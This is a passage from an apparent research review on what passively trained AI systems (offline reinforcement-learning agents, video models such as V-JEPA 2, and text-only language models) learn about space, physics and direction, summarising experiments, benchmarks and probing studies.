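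The experiment can't show whether passive training produces poor representations, because sharing layers both gave the passive network a representation learned through acting and reduced what it could change. Ostrovski and colleagues favor the second explanation, that a network with most of its layers fixed has less freedom to extrapolate wrongly.

Another of their experiments counts against a general failure of representation. They trained the whole passive network to reproduce the active network's estimates for every move, including moves the active agent hadn't made. The gap shrank greatly and closed entirely in some games. In those games, the passive network had formed a good enough representation from another agent's images but had lacked information about the moves not taken. The gap remained in other games, so missing information may not be the whole explanation.

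*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) found that the passive agent's representations had a lower rank, meaning that the network's activity varied in fewer independent directions. A lower rank could make situations harder to tell apart, but it could also be a side effect of training on badly estimated values. It doesn't show that the passive agent knew less about space. Probing each network for the ball's position would test that more directly, but Ostrovski and colleagues didn't do this.

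### Passive agents with a world model

The Atari agents learned values without a world model. An agent that also learns how its environment works might depend less on who collected the data, because a push has the same effect whoever does it. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested this with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and then trains its policy on sequences of events the model predicts. They used 31 tasks, most of them in robot simulations.

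The passive agents again often did worse. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The places along its route had a median of 650 recorded visits, compared with 37 for the places along the route of a passive agent trained on the same data in the same order. The passive agent had found routes that worked in its world model but led to places the data hardly covered, where the model's predictions were poor. An active agent that tried such a route would have recorded what really happened and corrected its model.

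Chen and colleagues then gave a passive agent an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every stage of training. DreamerV3's policy chooses actions using the codes its world model produces, so the two agents had the same internal representation. The gap almost vanished in a task with a one-legged hopping robot but remained large in one with a four-legged robot. Passive training can therefore produce a poor policy even when the representation is as good as the active agent's.

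Broader data removed much of the passive agents' disadvantage. When an active agent collected data by going where several versions of its model disagreed, passive agents trained on these data generally did better than it did. But the active agent's task policy was separate and played no part in collecting the data, so it couldn't test its own mistakes either. Exploration alone was also inefficient for two hard tasks, because much of the data was irrelevant to them. In one of these, rewarding the collecting agent for both exploration and success worked better. Data from only the second half of the active agent's training, when it was most skilled, gave worse results than data from all of its training.

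Passive agents could also catch up by collecting a little data themselves. Chen and colleagues had a passive agent collect another 2,000 steps whenever its prediction errors on its own test runs exceeded 1.35 times its errors on the recordings. The extra data amounted to about 6% of the original recordings and brought the agent's performance close to the active agent's. The 6% doesn't include the test runs, which also required the agent to act.

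### Data that suit any learner

If a policy has to find its own mistakes but a world model mainly needs coverage, someone else could collect the world model's data. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) supports this with two sets of robot data. Each combined the same 200 expert demonstrations with 1,000 further attempts. In one set, these attempts came from an early policy that tried a wide range of actions, and in the other they came from the final, more uniform policy. A fixed network encoded all the images, so the choice of data couldn't affect the visual representation. The world model trained on the wider range of actions, none of which it had chosen, made smaller prediction errors on both tasks at every time horizon tested.

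The same is true of play. Yin and colleagues trained a video model on six hours of people playing freely with the robot. Its visual error on clips of missed grasps was 0.071, lower than that of the model trained on demonstrations but higher than that of the model trained on the robot's own play. On clips of successful grasps, all three models had errors between 0.082 and 0.086, as we would expect if the data differed mainly in how many failures it contained.

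Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, give a mathematical reason why some data teach so little about actions. They measure the information that an action carries about the next state once the current state is known, which they write as

I(A; S′ | S)

Suppose a door opens whenever someone pushes it and otherwise stays shut. If everyone in the recordings pushes, the action carries 0 bits of information about the outcome, because the door always opens. If people wait 5% of the time, it carries 0.29 bits, and if they wait half the time, 1 bit. Bateman and colleagues prove that knowing the action can't improve a model's predictions by more than this amount, measured over the same situations and actions.

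Bateman and colleagues rewarded a simulated robot for actions with distinctive results and for reaching states that were rare in the data. When a world model was trained on 3,000 demonstrations plus 500 episodes collected this way, its predictions followed the gripper's commands as well as those of a model trained on 300,000 expert episodes. The reward depended on gaps in the data, not on the errors of a particular world model. They think that a model and its data are largely separable, so data useful to one model should be useful to another. If so, someone has to act to fill the gaps, but it doesn't have to be the learner.

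Choosing data for a particular learner may still help when the aim is skill. *RECALL* (2026) describes a robot policy that succeeded in 59.8% of attempts. Additional demonstrations from the usual starting positions raised this to 60.2%, while additional demonstrations from situations in which the policy was uncertain raised it to 72.4%. The comparison doesn't show that the demonstrations had to be chosen using this policy's uncertainty, since those chosen using a different policy's uncertainty might have helped as much.

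### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should learn mainly from data they generate by acting. Human data contain only what people already know, and a fixed procedure for producing new data soon becomes too easy for an improving agent. The data an agent generates by acting get harder as it improves. They want these agents to learn continuously over long periods, act through more than conversation, and receive rewards from measurable consequences, such as exam results or heart rate, rather than from a person's opinion of their plans.

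Silver and Sutton's main example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a formal system that checks them. They also imagine an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago, which might explain physical events as the work of spirits. They argue that without tests against reality, an agent becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

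This is a strong argument that new knowledge requires someone to act, but it doesn't show that the learner must be the one acting. AlphaProof had no body, and another network could have trained on its hundred million proofs. The tandem experiments suggest that such a network might be worse at searching for proofs, although its data would have come from an improving agent. Silver has since taken the argument further. His new laboratory aims to build a system that learns everything from its own experience, with no pre-training, according to Huang and Lin, two of its investors, in their announcement *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

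### Joining observation and action

Fung and colleagues propose combining learning from observation, which they call System A, with learning from action, which they call System B. System A can use very large datasets but can't choose what data to collect next. System B can discover new solutions but needs a great many attempts, especially when the body can move in many ways.

Infants seem to learn both by watching and by acting. Dupoux and colleagues point out that six-month-olds can tell apart the faces of several species, including monkeys, but by nine months infants have specialized in human faces, which they have learned mostly by watching. Learning to walk takes trial and error, and infants don't begin by imitating how adults walk.

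In the proposal, System A gives System B a compact representation of the situation, a world model for trying out plans, and a measure of surprise that can guide exploration. System B returns data that fill gaps in System A's knowledge, or that System B happens to collect while pursuing a goal. Fung and colleagues suggest building a robot that learns a world model from its own video stream and from random movements, much as babies do.

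A third part, System M, would decide when to watch, act or replay old experience, based on signals such as prediction error. Dupoux and colleagues think its rules should be built in, much as evolution builds some into animals. They call the design only a blueprint and acknowledge that getting it started is a problem, because System A needs data from useful actions, System B needs a representation good enough to choose those actions, and System M needs reliable error signals from both. They propose imitating evolution by optimizing the starting state of all three parts over many simulated lifetimes. Chen and colleagues' agent, which collected new data when its prediction errors grew too large, used a much simpler version of such a controller. It avoided the startup problem because it could begin with another agent's recordings.

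## What models trained only to watch video learn about space and physics

Most of the video that a passive learner could train on was filmed by people and has no action labels. V-JEPA 2, which Assran and colleagues trained on more than a million hours of internet video, is one of the models built to learn from such footage. Researchers have tested what these models predict objects will do, what their internal representations encode, and how much action-labeled data they need to control a robot.

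### Predicting codes instead of pixels

V-JEPA 2 has a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA network encodes the visible part of the data and uses that code to predict the code of the hidden part. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) describe how this works in V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*.

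Each training clip has 16 frames and lasts three seconds. The program cuts it into 1,568 small blocks, each 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and two frames long, and hides large areas of the picture for the whole clip. An encoder turns the visible blocks into codes, which are lists of numbers. A predictor receives these codes and the positions of the hidden blocks, and it predicts the codes of the hidden blocks. A second copy of the encoder, which receives the whole clip, supplies the correct answers. Training minimizes the difference:

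Loss = |P(E(x), m) − E′(y)|

Here x is the visible part of the clip, y is the hidden part, and m gives the positions of the hidden blocks. E is the encoder, E′ is its copy, and P is the predictor.

This loss has an easy but useless solution. If the encoder and its copy gave every block the same code, the predictor would always be right, though the code would contain no information. Researchers call this collapse. To avoid it, training adjusts E and P to reduce the loss but never adjusts E′ for that purpose. Instead, the connections of the copy (θ′) slowly follow those of the encoder (θ):

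θ′ ← α·θ′ + (1 − α)·θ

With α = 0.998, the copy moves 0.2% of the way toward the encoder at each step, so it takes about 350 steps to close half of any gap between them. Training therefore can't reduce the error by simplifying the correct answers along with the encoder's predictions. This usually prevents collapse, but nothing in the loss rules it out. Garrido and colleagues stopped training before the adjustments to the network became very small, because the encoders would have partly collapsed at that stage.

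VideoMAE models also learn by filling in hidden blocks of video, but they predict the pixels. Suppose a leaf in the wind is equally likely to look light (1) or dark (0) in the next frame. A network that minimizes squared error will predict 0.5, and its average squared error will stay at 0.25 however long it trains. A JEPA can leave the leaf's brightness out of its codes and use them for things it can predict, such as the path of a moving object. Fung and colleagues think this makes JEPAs better suited to planning than models that generate every pixel or word. But the encoder may also drop an unpredictable detail that matters, such as whether a cup is about to slip.

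### Measuring surprise

Psychologists study what infants expect by showing them a possible event and a matching impossible one, and recording which they look at longer. Garrido and colleagues applied this method to V-JEPA. They gave the network the first C frames of a short stretch of video, had it predict the codes of the next M frames, and compared these with the codes of the real frames:

Surprise = |P(E(first C frames)) − E′(next M frames)|

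The network passed if this error, averaged over the whole video, was larger for the impossible video in a pair, so guessing would give 50%. The network had no training on the task.

V-JEPA was right for 98% of the pairs in IntPhys, a set of simple computer animations. It was right for 66% of the pairs in GRASP, which covers more physical principles, and 62% in InfLevel-lab, which uses films of real objects. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. The researchers then trained a smaller V-JEPA five times on tutorial videos and compared it with 20 untrained networks:

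| What the network should expect | Test | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects keep existing when out of view | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Objects follow continuous paths | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Objects pushed off a platform fall | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Unsupported objects fall | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Objects don't change direction by themselves | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

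The untrained networks beat chance on some GRASP tests because the paired videos differ in superficial ways. Training did not significantly improve scores on tests of whether solid objects pass through each other or whether a struck object moves. The researchers chose the number of context frames that worked best for each principle, so these scores are close to the best the network could achieve. Using a fixed number lowered them only slightly.

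The kind of video mattered more than the amount. A network trained on only 128 hours of tutorials, which it saw many times, scored above 70% on every IntPhys principle. A network trained on about 168 hours of short clips of people moving, throwing and uncovering things scored close to chance. Close-up footage of other people handling objects was evidently not enough by itself.

### A harder test

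*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay out of view for longer. Each scene comes in four versions. For example, a ball rolls down a path that either is clear or has a brick on it, and the ball either rolls straight on or changes course. Rolling straight on is possible only when the path is clear, so a model can't succeed by always rating the same movement as more plausible.

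| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Cosmos, a video generator | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that accepts video | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | – | 96.4% |

Cosmos predicts a compressed version of the picture rather than the abstract codes a JEPA predicts, so its score of 85.4% on the easier test suggests that a model doesn't need to be a JEPA to do well there. Limited memory may explain part of the drop on the harder test. V-JEPA processes three or four seconds of video at a time, but the new videos last about ten, so an object can disappear before the segment being processed begins.

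Later studies trained probes on labeled examples from IntPhys 2 to test whether the networks encode more about physics than their prediction errors show. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, counted a scene as correct only if the probe rated both possible videos above both impossible ones, which happens by chance one time in six. A probe that could compare different moments in a video succeeded on 73.9% of scenes with the original VideoMAE and 66.0% with V-JEPA 2. With only 51 test scenes, most differences between these two families of models could be due to chance. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) judged videos one at a time and found accuracies between about 55% and 68%, with video generators doing about as well as networks such as V-JEPA 2. These results suggest that networks trained to predict pixels also encode some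 information about physics, even if their prediction errors don't reflect it well.

The surprise measure itself now looks doubtful. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, animated a ball falling toward either a solid platform or a hole. In some videos the ball stopped at the height of the platform, and in others it fell past. V-JEPA 2's average error was larger when the ball stopped, whether it was over the platform or the hole. The error was therefore smaller for a ball passing through the solid platform than for one landing on it, so the larger error for a ball stopping in midair over the hole may not reflect knowledge of gravity. When the researchers set a single cutoff for calling a video impossible, it wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible ones.

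V-JEPA's high GRASP scores for gravity and support don't show that it represents support. A sudden stop may be harder to predict than continued motion. A network that predicted falling objects would keep falling would do well on tests in which the impossible object hovers, even if it had learned nothing about what holds objects up.

### Speed, direction and height in the picture

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) probed V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 for simpler properties, using videos of a single rolling ball. The ball's speed could be read from the earliest layers, but its direction became readable only about a third of the way through the network. Probes that separated possible from impossible IntPhys videos began to work at the same depth.

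The two abilities nevertheless used almost entirely different directions in the network's activity. A video game simulator stores an object's velocity once and uses it for every calculation, whereas V-JEPA 2 seems to encode motion separately for separate purposes. It represents the ball's direction as a position on a circle, spread over dozens of dimensions, but it may not be able to use that same code for every task that depends on direction.

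*V-JEPA-LM* (2026) compares what linear probes can read from video and image networks:

| Network | Forward or backward | Speed | Direction of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 80.8% | 81.2% | 98.8% |
| VideoMAE | 65.1% | 76.8% | 95.7% |
| SigLIP, trained on images with captions | 65.3% | 73.5% | 97.4% |

Training on video made little difference to identifying an object's direction of motion, presumably because its position in successive frames is enough to reveal it. V-JEPA's main advantage was telling whether a video was playing forward or backward. A learner needs that information to infer from falling objects which way is down.

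These tests all concern motion across the picture, so they don't show whether a passively trained network distinguishes height from distance. To find out, researchers have to test it on depth, for example by moving a robot's hand to a target.

### Adding 62 hours of robot recordings

Assran and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2's encoder after its video training, so robot data could not change how it encoded images. They then trained a new predictor on about 23,000 short recordings of robot arms. Each frame came with the hand's position, its orientation and how far the gripper was open. The change in these values from one frame to the next served as the action label. The recordings had no rewards or task descriptions, and they included failed attempts.

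To control an arm, the system receives a picture of the goal. It searches for the sequence of movements whose predicted result is closest to the goal in code:

minimize |P(a₁ … a_T; s, z) − z_goal|

where z is the code of the current picture, s is the state of the hand and a₁ to a_T are the planned actions. The search starts with random movements, keeps the best, and generates new ones similar to them. The arm makes the first movement of the best plan, takes a new picture and plans again. With 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, choosing one movement took 16 seconds.

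The researchers ran each task ten times in each of two laboratories and compared the results with those of Octo, a program that imitates recorded robot movements. Octo had trained on over a million robot recordings and then on the full collection that the 62 hours came from.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
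| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

For the last two tasks, people also supplied pictures of two intermediate stages, which helped the system because it can't plan far ahead. A version of Cosmos trained on the same robot data reached its targets 80% of the time but never completed the pick-and-place tasks. It took four minutes to choose each movement.

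In three reaching tests, the V-JEPA 2 system used a single camera to bring the robot's hand within four centimeters of its target. The planner compares the encoder's codes, so these must change with depth as well as with position across the picture. The encoder never trained on the robot recordings, so this sensitivity to depth came from internet video and photographs. That sensitivity may be less precise than the final positions suggest, because the robot corrects itself after every movement. In one example the researchers examined, the movement the model rated best was in the right direction but only about half as long as the correct one.

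The system had less than one hour of robot recordings for every 16,000 hours of internet video. The recorded actions were needed mainly to teach it how this arm's movements change the picture, which the video did not show. The 62 hours of robot recordings were enough for simple tasks at a table, but the minimum was not measured. The readings of the hand's position also gave the predictor spatial information that did not come from video. Training the same predictor on an untrained encoder would show how much the video contributed.

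The link between actions and pictures also depended on the camera's position. The arm's base was often out of view, so the model lacked the information to work out which way a command such as "10 centimeters to the left" would move the hand in the picture. Assran and colleagues manually tried several camera positions before they found one that worked. A robot might solve this problem by itself if it could move its arm a little and watch the result, matching movements to sensations as Poincaré described.

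### Inferring actions from video

Because robot recordings are scarce, researchers have also looked for ways to get action labels from video. Google DeepMind's Genie, introduced in 2024, learned from about 30,000 hours of video of two-dimensional platform games, with no record of the buttons the players pressed.

One part of Genie receives the frames so far and the next frame, and sums up the change as one of eight codes. These codes are its latent actions. A second part receives the frames so far and the code, and has to predict the next frame:

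c = q(x₁ … xₜ, xₜ₊₁)

x̂ₜ₊₁ = d(x₁ … xₜ, c)

Here c is the code, x₁ to xₜ are the frames so far, and x̂ₜ₊₁ is the prediction of the next one.

A choice among eight codes carries only three bits, far too little to describe a picture. The second part already has the scenery and the character's position from earlier frames, so the code is most useful if it carries what can't be predicted from them. In a platform game, that is mostly what the player does. After training, a person can choose a code at each step and play inside the video that Genie generates.

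This bottleneck can be too large or too small. If the code could be as large as a picture, it could contain the next frame, and it would no longer work as a control. *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision* (Fang, 2026) cites a study in which overly strict limits turned latent actions into useless noise.

Even when a model learns good latent action codes, video alone can't show which button or motor command each code corresponds to, but a few labeled recordings can. In one experiment by Genie's developers, an agent that had learned to play from latent actions needed only about 200 labeled examples to do as well as one trained on the true actions. A robot arm will probably need more, because "hand moves left" requires different joint movements in different postures.

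Latent actions can also include events that nobody controls. In videos of coin tosses, the outcome can't be predicted from earlier frames, so the code may come to mean "heads" or "tails". A planner that treated this code as an action would plan as if it could choose how the coin lands. Action labels reveal the mistake, because the same labeled action sometimes gives heads and sometimes tails.

### LeCun's position

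LeCun, a co-author of both V-JEPA studies, doesn't argue for observation alone. Assran and colleagues cite him for the aim of learning to understand the world and act "largely by observation", but they also describe predicting the effects of one's own actions as essential for planning. Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that V-JEPA predicts only as an observer. They suggest that its failures with collisions and solid objects might have to do with its low frame rate, the rarity of such events in its training videos, or the need to interact with objects to learn how they interact.

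AMI Labs, which LeCun chairs, takes the same approach. In its founding statement, reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), the company promises world models that learn abstract representations of sensor data and ignore unpredictable details. Serena's *AMI Labs*, a page by one of the company's investors, adds that the models should predict the consequences of actions so that they can plan. LeCun therefore disagrees with Silver and Sutton mainly about where most of the training data should come from, since both sides want agents that can predict what their actions will do.

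Recent work on JEPAs has moved toward action. Garrido and colleagues had suggested that a hierarchical JEPA, which makes predictions at several levels of abstraction, might handle interactions between objects better. According to French Tech Journal (2026), the paper and code for such a model, H-JEPA, came out on October 5, 2026, and changes to the code suggest the team was adding experiments with robot recordings until shortly before the release. RoboJEPA, announced the same day, has predictors with up to 8 billion adjustable connections, compared with about 300 million in V-JEPA 2's robot predictor. It covers several kinds of robot, and its developers report that planning improves steadily with computing power.

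### Video from infants' head cameras

Internet video differs from what an infant sees because infants turn their own heads and bring objects close to their faces. A network trained on video from an infant's head camera benefits from those choices without making them itself. The network resembles the carried kitten in Held and Hein's carousel, except that the kitten could feel itself move.

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from three children aged 6 to 32 months. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, which is chance. A V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%, and V-JEPA 2 scored 52%, less than it did in Bordes and colleagues' tests. Nearly every network fails this test, so it can't show which kind of video is better. Su and colleagues suggest adding records of the children's movements,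 and note that BabyView, a newer collection, includes motion-sensor readings.

Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, trained a V-JEPA on BabyView's video, about 868 hours, without the motion readings. The network stayed near 50% on Physical Concepts, a set of simple animations. On the original IntPhys, it reached the mid-50s when they measured its error only where and when the impossible event became visible.

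The researchers also checked whether the error arose in the area of the impossible event. Early in training, the network passed 47 of 150 pairs both in that area and on the whole picture. It passed 19 pairs only on the whole picture, so errors elsewhere had produced the correct answer. It passed another 24 only in the relevant area, because errors elsewhere had hidden the correct response. The network trained on video from the three children dropped from about 80% to 54% on one principle when the researchers counted only the relevant area.

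These results are weak evidence against learning from an infant's view, because the networks had little training. Counting repeats, Xu and Cai's network processed 2.7 million clips and Su and colleagues' about 470,000. Garrido and colleagues' networks processed about 276 million, even when they had only 128 hours of unique video. Nobody has yet trained networks that much on head-camera video, with and without the motion readings. Doing so would directly test whether knowing the child's movements helps.

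A 2023 study by Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood had a more positive result. It compared vision networks with newborn chicks raised seeing only one object. The researchers rebuilt the chicks' chambers in a video game engine, recorded what a simulated animal would see as it moved around, and trained networks on the images, using their order in time. Like the chicks, the networks learned to recognize the object from new angles. The simulated animal's movement supplied the varied views, but the networks didn't control it. The study tested only object recognition, so it doesn't show what the networks had learned about distance.

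### A random walk through an empty room

Fang asked whether physical interaction can give a world model spatial structure without language. An agent took 100,000 random steps in an empty grid room, seeing only the squares near it. An encoder turned each view into a code, and a predictor learned to estimate the next code from the current one and the agent's action.

A linear probe on the trained encoder identified which of four directions the agent was facing with 64.7% accuracy, compared with 54.7% for an untrained encoder. Training also raised the correlation between how close two places were and how similar their codes were, from 0.029 to 0.144. Training therefore added a little spatial structure, but the untrained encoder already provided most of the information about direction.

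The experiment does not show that the structure came from interaction. Fang did not train a version without the actions, so predicting ordered views might have been enough to produce it. The agent also moved at random, so a passive learner with the same records would have learned the same thing. Collapse was a problem here too. With a stronger constraint, all the codes became identical and the probe did no better than chance. Even with the weaker constraint, the average distance between codes shrank by 93% during training.

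Random movement also failed in a less open environment. In a grid of four rooms joined by narrow doorways, the agent took less than 3% of its steps outside its starting room, and the probe's accuracy in identifying the agent's direction never exceeded 30%.

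## What models trained only on text represent about direction and distance

A video network receives pictures of things rising, falling and moving away. A language model trained only on text is a passive learner that predicts the next word, with no camera, body or action labels. If it represents which way is up, or how far Rome is from Paris, that information has to come from how people use words.

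### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey with it, and what the speaker intends to convey concerns something outside language. They conclude that no amount of text contains this relation, because text contains only the expressions. The problem they describe is a version of Harnad's symbol grounding problem.

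In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and over time it learns to predict B's replies to A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply with praise, because B often praised A's ideas, but it couldn't build one because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. When a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus can't give any useful advice.

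Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots can give sensible advice, but many of them have also trained on images and on people's ratings of their answers, so they aren't a clean test of the argument. Language models also train on a large share of what people have published, including a good deal about bears, whereas the octopus had only the messages of two people.

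The argument is stronger when it concerns reference. An octopus that had read every book could give excellent instructions but still be unable to pick a coconut out of a pile of objects. Bender and Koller imagine a similar test for a machine trained on English text and on photographs, with nothing connecting the two. If asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping, the machine could not link the word "dog" to any part of the picture.

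Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that meaning comes from conceptual role, or how a system's internal states relate to one another. On this view, a model that relates "above" correctly to "below", "under" and "fall" has learned an important part of what "above" means, even if it can't point upward. Both sides can accept that a model might learn relations between words from text, but they disagree about what counts as meaning.

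### How a map gets into text

People who write about a town tend to mention its neighbors. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, express this as

P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(dᵢⱼ)

where P(i) is how often the name of place i appears, P(i, j) is how often two names appear near each other, and C depends only on the distance d between the places.

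Suppose three towns, Ash, Birch and Cedar, lie on a straight road. In a collection of text, the names Ash and Birch appear together eight times as often as they would by chance, Birch and Cedar four times, and Ash and Cedar twice. If this ratio shrinks with distance, Ash and Cedar are farthest apart, so Birch is between them. If the ratio halves with every 10 kilometers, Birch must be 10 kilometers from Ash and 20 from Cedar, because the two shorter distances have to add up to the longest.

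A simple program can turn such counts into word vectors, one fixed list of numbers for each word. Karkada and colleagues proved that if the formula holds for evenly spaced places, a linear probe can recover their coordinates from the vectors. They also calculated the pattern the formula predicts for the 48 contiguous US states and found that it agreed well with real word vectors and with the internal activity of a large language model.

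The pattern doesn't depend on a few telltale sentences. The months of the year form a circle in word vectors, and it remained after the researchers deleted every count of two months appearing together. Words whose use varies with the season, such as "ski" and "beach", were enough to put the months in order. The researchers expect words whose use varies by region to do the same for places.

Text can contain spatial information about places nobody has visited. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) cites a 2012 study by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh, which found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth.

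However, the counts for Ash, Birch and Cedar would be the same if the road ran the other way. Rotating or mirroring a map leaves every distance unchanged, so counts that depend only on distance can't show which way is north. A text may state that Ash is north of Birch, but that only connects the map to the word "north".

### Direction words in a grid world

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether language models can infer one direction from another, as a person who learns which way is north also knows which way is south. They represented small worlds in text as grids of zeros containing a single 1. They prompted GPT-3 with 20 grids, each labeled with the location of the 1, such as "right" or "northeast", followed by a new, unlabeled grid.

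In some tests, the prompt included examples of the correct word in other grids. In others it did not, such as when the examples covered north, east and northeast but the new grid called for "southwest".

The internet is full of tables and matrices, so GPT-3 might have memorized that "top" goes with the first row. The researchers therefore repeated the tests in rotated worlds. If the examples called the right-hand side "north", for instance, the left-hand side had to be "south", and a memorized answer would be wrong. For pairs such as left and right, they swapped the two words.

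They also made random worlds by shuffling the words among the positions, so that north and south might no longer be opposite each other. A model that relied on the learned relations between the words would do badly there, but one that just matched the new grid to the most similar example could still do well with words from the prompt.

| Test of GPT-3 | True world | Rotated or swapped | Random | Guessing among the direction words |
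|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial words from the prompt | 45% | 44% | 16% | 16% |
| Compass words from the prompt | 43% | 46% | 18% | 13% |
| Spatial words not in the prompt | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass words not in the prompt | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |

GPT-3 did about equally well in the true and rotated worlds and much worse in the random ones, so it was evidently using relations it had learned from text. Ruling out words it had already seen would have improved its odds on new ones just as much in the random worlds, so that can't explain the difference. Four smaller models did little or no better than guessing.

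The experiment also suggests that text leaves little undetermined in this case. A model that has learned how the compass directions relate to one another can still map them onto a square grid in eight ways (four rotations and their mirror images). An example of north narrows these to two, since east could be on either side, and an example of east then determines which is correct.

GPT-3 was still wrong about 70% of the time on new words, and the grids it was given were made of text. In a printed grid, "up" means an earlier row of characters, and nothing in the experiment connected the word to gravity or to a picture.

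### Above and below in newer models

A model could succeed on the grids without having an orderly internal representation of direction. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) looked for one in Llama 3.2, a small model from 2024. The researchers gave the model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and recorded its internal activity. Probes identified the relation almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence of an orderly representation, since the sentence contains the word "above".

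The researchers reduced the model's activity for spatial words to the three dimensions in which it varied most. In those dimensions, the directions for "above" and "below" were within 12° of being opposites, and the direction for "diagonally above and right" was within 8° of the sum of "above" and "right". The pattern was much weaker in the full activity, where "left" and "right" were 15° from being opposites, "above" and "below" 63°, and "in front" and "behind" 84° (90° would mean no relation). The orderly layout accounts for only part of how the model encodes these words. The researchers also report evidence from interventions that the model uses this part to make predictions. They didn't study distance.

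*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), which covers several kinds of spatial reasoning, reports that probes could explain at most 37% to 40% of the variation in the relevant spatial quantities. Replacing activity in the middle layers shifted the models' answers in the expected direction, so the answers depended on that activity. But the features involved in relations, orientation and coordinates overlapped little, so a model may answer questions about "above" and about map positions without drawing on a common representation of space.

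### Reading coordinates out of a language model

Researchers can test how models represent distance by using real places. Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places around the world and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activations. They scored the probes with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average location. On places not used to train them, the probes for the largest model scored 0.91 for the world and 0.86 for the United States, but only 0.36 for New York City, perhaps because many of the places there are obscure.

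Gurnee and Tegmark raised the objection that the map might be in the probe rather than the model. If the model encoded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn where each country is and put every place at its country's center. To check, they left whole countries out of the probe's training. Normally, the probe put about 7% of other places closer to a place's true location than the place itself. This rose to 16% when the place's country was left out, still much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance.

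In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran the test with word vectors, averaging the vectors of the words in each name with no further processing. These averages scored between 0.50 and 0.59, compared with about 0.87 for the smallest Llama-2. Vectors for individual Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places with the same name, reached 0.79. Half of Llama-2's predictions fell within about 760 kilometers of the true location, compared with 2,450 kilometers for the Wikipedia vectors.

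Most of Llama-2's advantage came from putting places in the right country. Always guessing the average location of each place's country would score 0.96, better than any of the models. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predictions and the true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the average.

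Llama-2 seems to encode location more finely than by country. After Barenholtz removed everything in its activity that a linear probe could use to identify the country, a new probe still ordered places within countries with a correlation of about 0.54. Overall, though, the result looks more like a good list of countries and regions, with a rough map inside each, than a detailed world map.

A model may also contain a readable map that it doesn't use. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual units whose activity followed location. Switching off one made the model worse at completing a sentence about Mount Etna with "Europe", and switching off another made it worse at naming the climate of tropical places. The model was therefore using geographical information, but knowing the region would be enough for both tasks. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a linear probe read the coordinates of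 Manhattan intersections from a trained network with an R² of 0.99, compared with about 0.5 for an untrained one. The paper doesn't treat this as evidence that the network uses the map, and bases its claim about use on separate experiments.

### Comparing people's and models' ratings of words

Coordinates are facts that people look up. Much of what people know about things comes from handling them, and Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested how much of that models pick up. They used two large collections of ratings for 4,442 English words. People had rated each word on 18 scales:

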